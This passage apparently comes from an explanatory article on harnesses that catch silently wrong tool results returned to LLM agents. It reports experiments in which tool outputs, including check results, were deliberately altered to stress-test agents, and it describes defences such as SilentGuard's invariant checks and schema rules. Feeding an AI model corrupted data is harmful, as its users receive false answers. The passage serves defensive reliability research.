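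In a harder test, the program altered each suitable result with a probability between 25% and 100%, including results that the agent requested as a check. A wrong result reached the agent in 1,054 runs, and in 101 of them the agent ran a relevant check and still adopted the wrong answer. In 78 of those, every relevant check had also returned altered data. In each of the other 23, at least one relevant check returned unaltered data, though not necessarily data that settled the question.

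In a smaller test, Tao and Yin isolated the effect of the evidence by controlling what the agent received in the second stage of 24 tasks, each run twice. With correct data, a fresh attempt succeeded 48 times out of 48 and a review 47 times. Both failed every time when the relevant values were altered throughout, so rewording the prompt can't make up for a check that returns the same wrong value.

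### Which wrong results a program can catch

Some wrong results contradict a rule that ordinary code can test. Others agree with every rule and are only false.

| Check | Example of what it catches | Example of what it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A negative number of items in stock | $450,000 attached to the wrong store |
| Matching identifiers | The record of a customer other than the one requested | A wrong balance in the right record |
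| Totals | Monthly sales that do not add up to the annual figure | Two stores with swapped names |
| Recalculation from the source table | Swapped names, wrong sums | A wrong entry in the source table |
| Second source | A wrong entry in the first source | An entry that one source copied from the other |

A total sometimes requires extra calls. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* describes SilentGuard, a harness that tests counts from databases. Suppose an agent asks how many tissue samples come from the liver and from women. If the database does not recognise the name of the second filter, it may ignore it and return the number of all liver samples. Nothing in the reply reveals this, so SilentGuard makes two more queries and tests whether

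liver and women + liver and not women = liver

In an invented example, a correct database might return counts of 60 and 90 for the two sexes and 150 for the total. A database that ignores the filter on sex would return 150 for all three, which cannot be correct because the counts for the two sexes would then add up to 300. The researchers tried plausible mistakes on 15 public research databases and found that 11 returned at least one wrong result without an error.

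The harness's response to a failed check matters as much as the check itself. Without protection, seven open models gave wrong answers in 74.0% of runs with a fault. When the harness only warned them that a result had failed, the rate was still 70.1%. Also allowing them to answer that the count could not be determined lowered the average to 18.2%, but individual models ranged from 0% to 59%. When SilentGuard withheld the value and accepted only counts that had passed the check, the rate fell to 1.7%. Liu and colleagues' ToolGate also withholds failed results.

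Withholding prevents wrong answers but leaves some tasks unanswered. In a mix of tasks where a quarter had a fault, SilentGuard answered 67% of all tasks, and 3.3% of those answers were wrong. Without protection, about 25% of answers would have been wrong. Its test is also less exact on live data than the equation suggests, because records can change between queries. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent the same query to a commercial service twice and got 3,216,043 results, then 3,216,042. A harness that required exact equality would have rejected a sound result.

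*SilentProbe* also suggests that many of these failures can be prevented before the call by putting a tool's rules in its machine-readable schema. One service for finding business contacts accepts "vp" as a job level. A search for "vice_president" returned no results and no error, so an agent could conclude that there were no vice presidents. Across 27 vendors, all 111 calls that broke a machine-readable rule returned an error. Of 61 calls that broke a rule written only in prose, 44 failed silently. For one such set of accepted values, models failed to use a valid value in all 88 attempts when the description gave only examples. When the schema listed the allowed values, none of 89 attempts failed this way.

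Tools that change data need a further precaution, since a database may take a moment to show a change. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) therefore proposes checks that only read data and can return true, false or unknown. If a payment is not visible yet, the check returns "unknown" and the harness looks again later, because a result of "false" could lead the harness to pay twice.

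To catch errors that satisfy every rule, the harness needs evidence that does not depend on the suspect result. Tao and Yin distinguish a new observation, a new route to the answer and a new source. Calling the tool again gives a new observation. Recalculating revenue from individual sales gives a new route. The Mars Climate Orbiter's onboard calculation likewise gave a new route to the result that the faulty ground program got wrong. A new source would be a different table or authority, such as the bank's record of the store's deposits. None of the 133 ToxicBench tasks they examined for such evidence offered a new source, so even a perfect score on those tasks would not show that an agent can detect errors in the data itself.

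Many tools are also the only source of the data they return. If an account service returns an outdated balance, there may be no other service that has the current one. The harness can compare the balance with the sum of the account's transactions, but the two will match if the service reads both from the same outdated copy.
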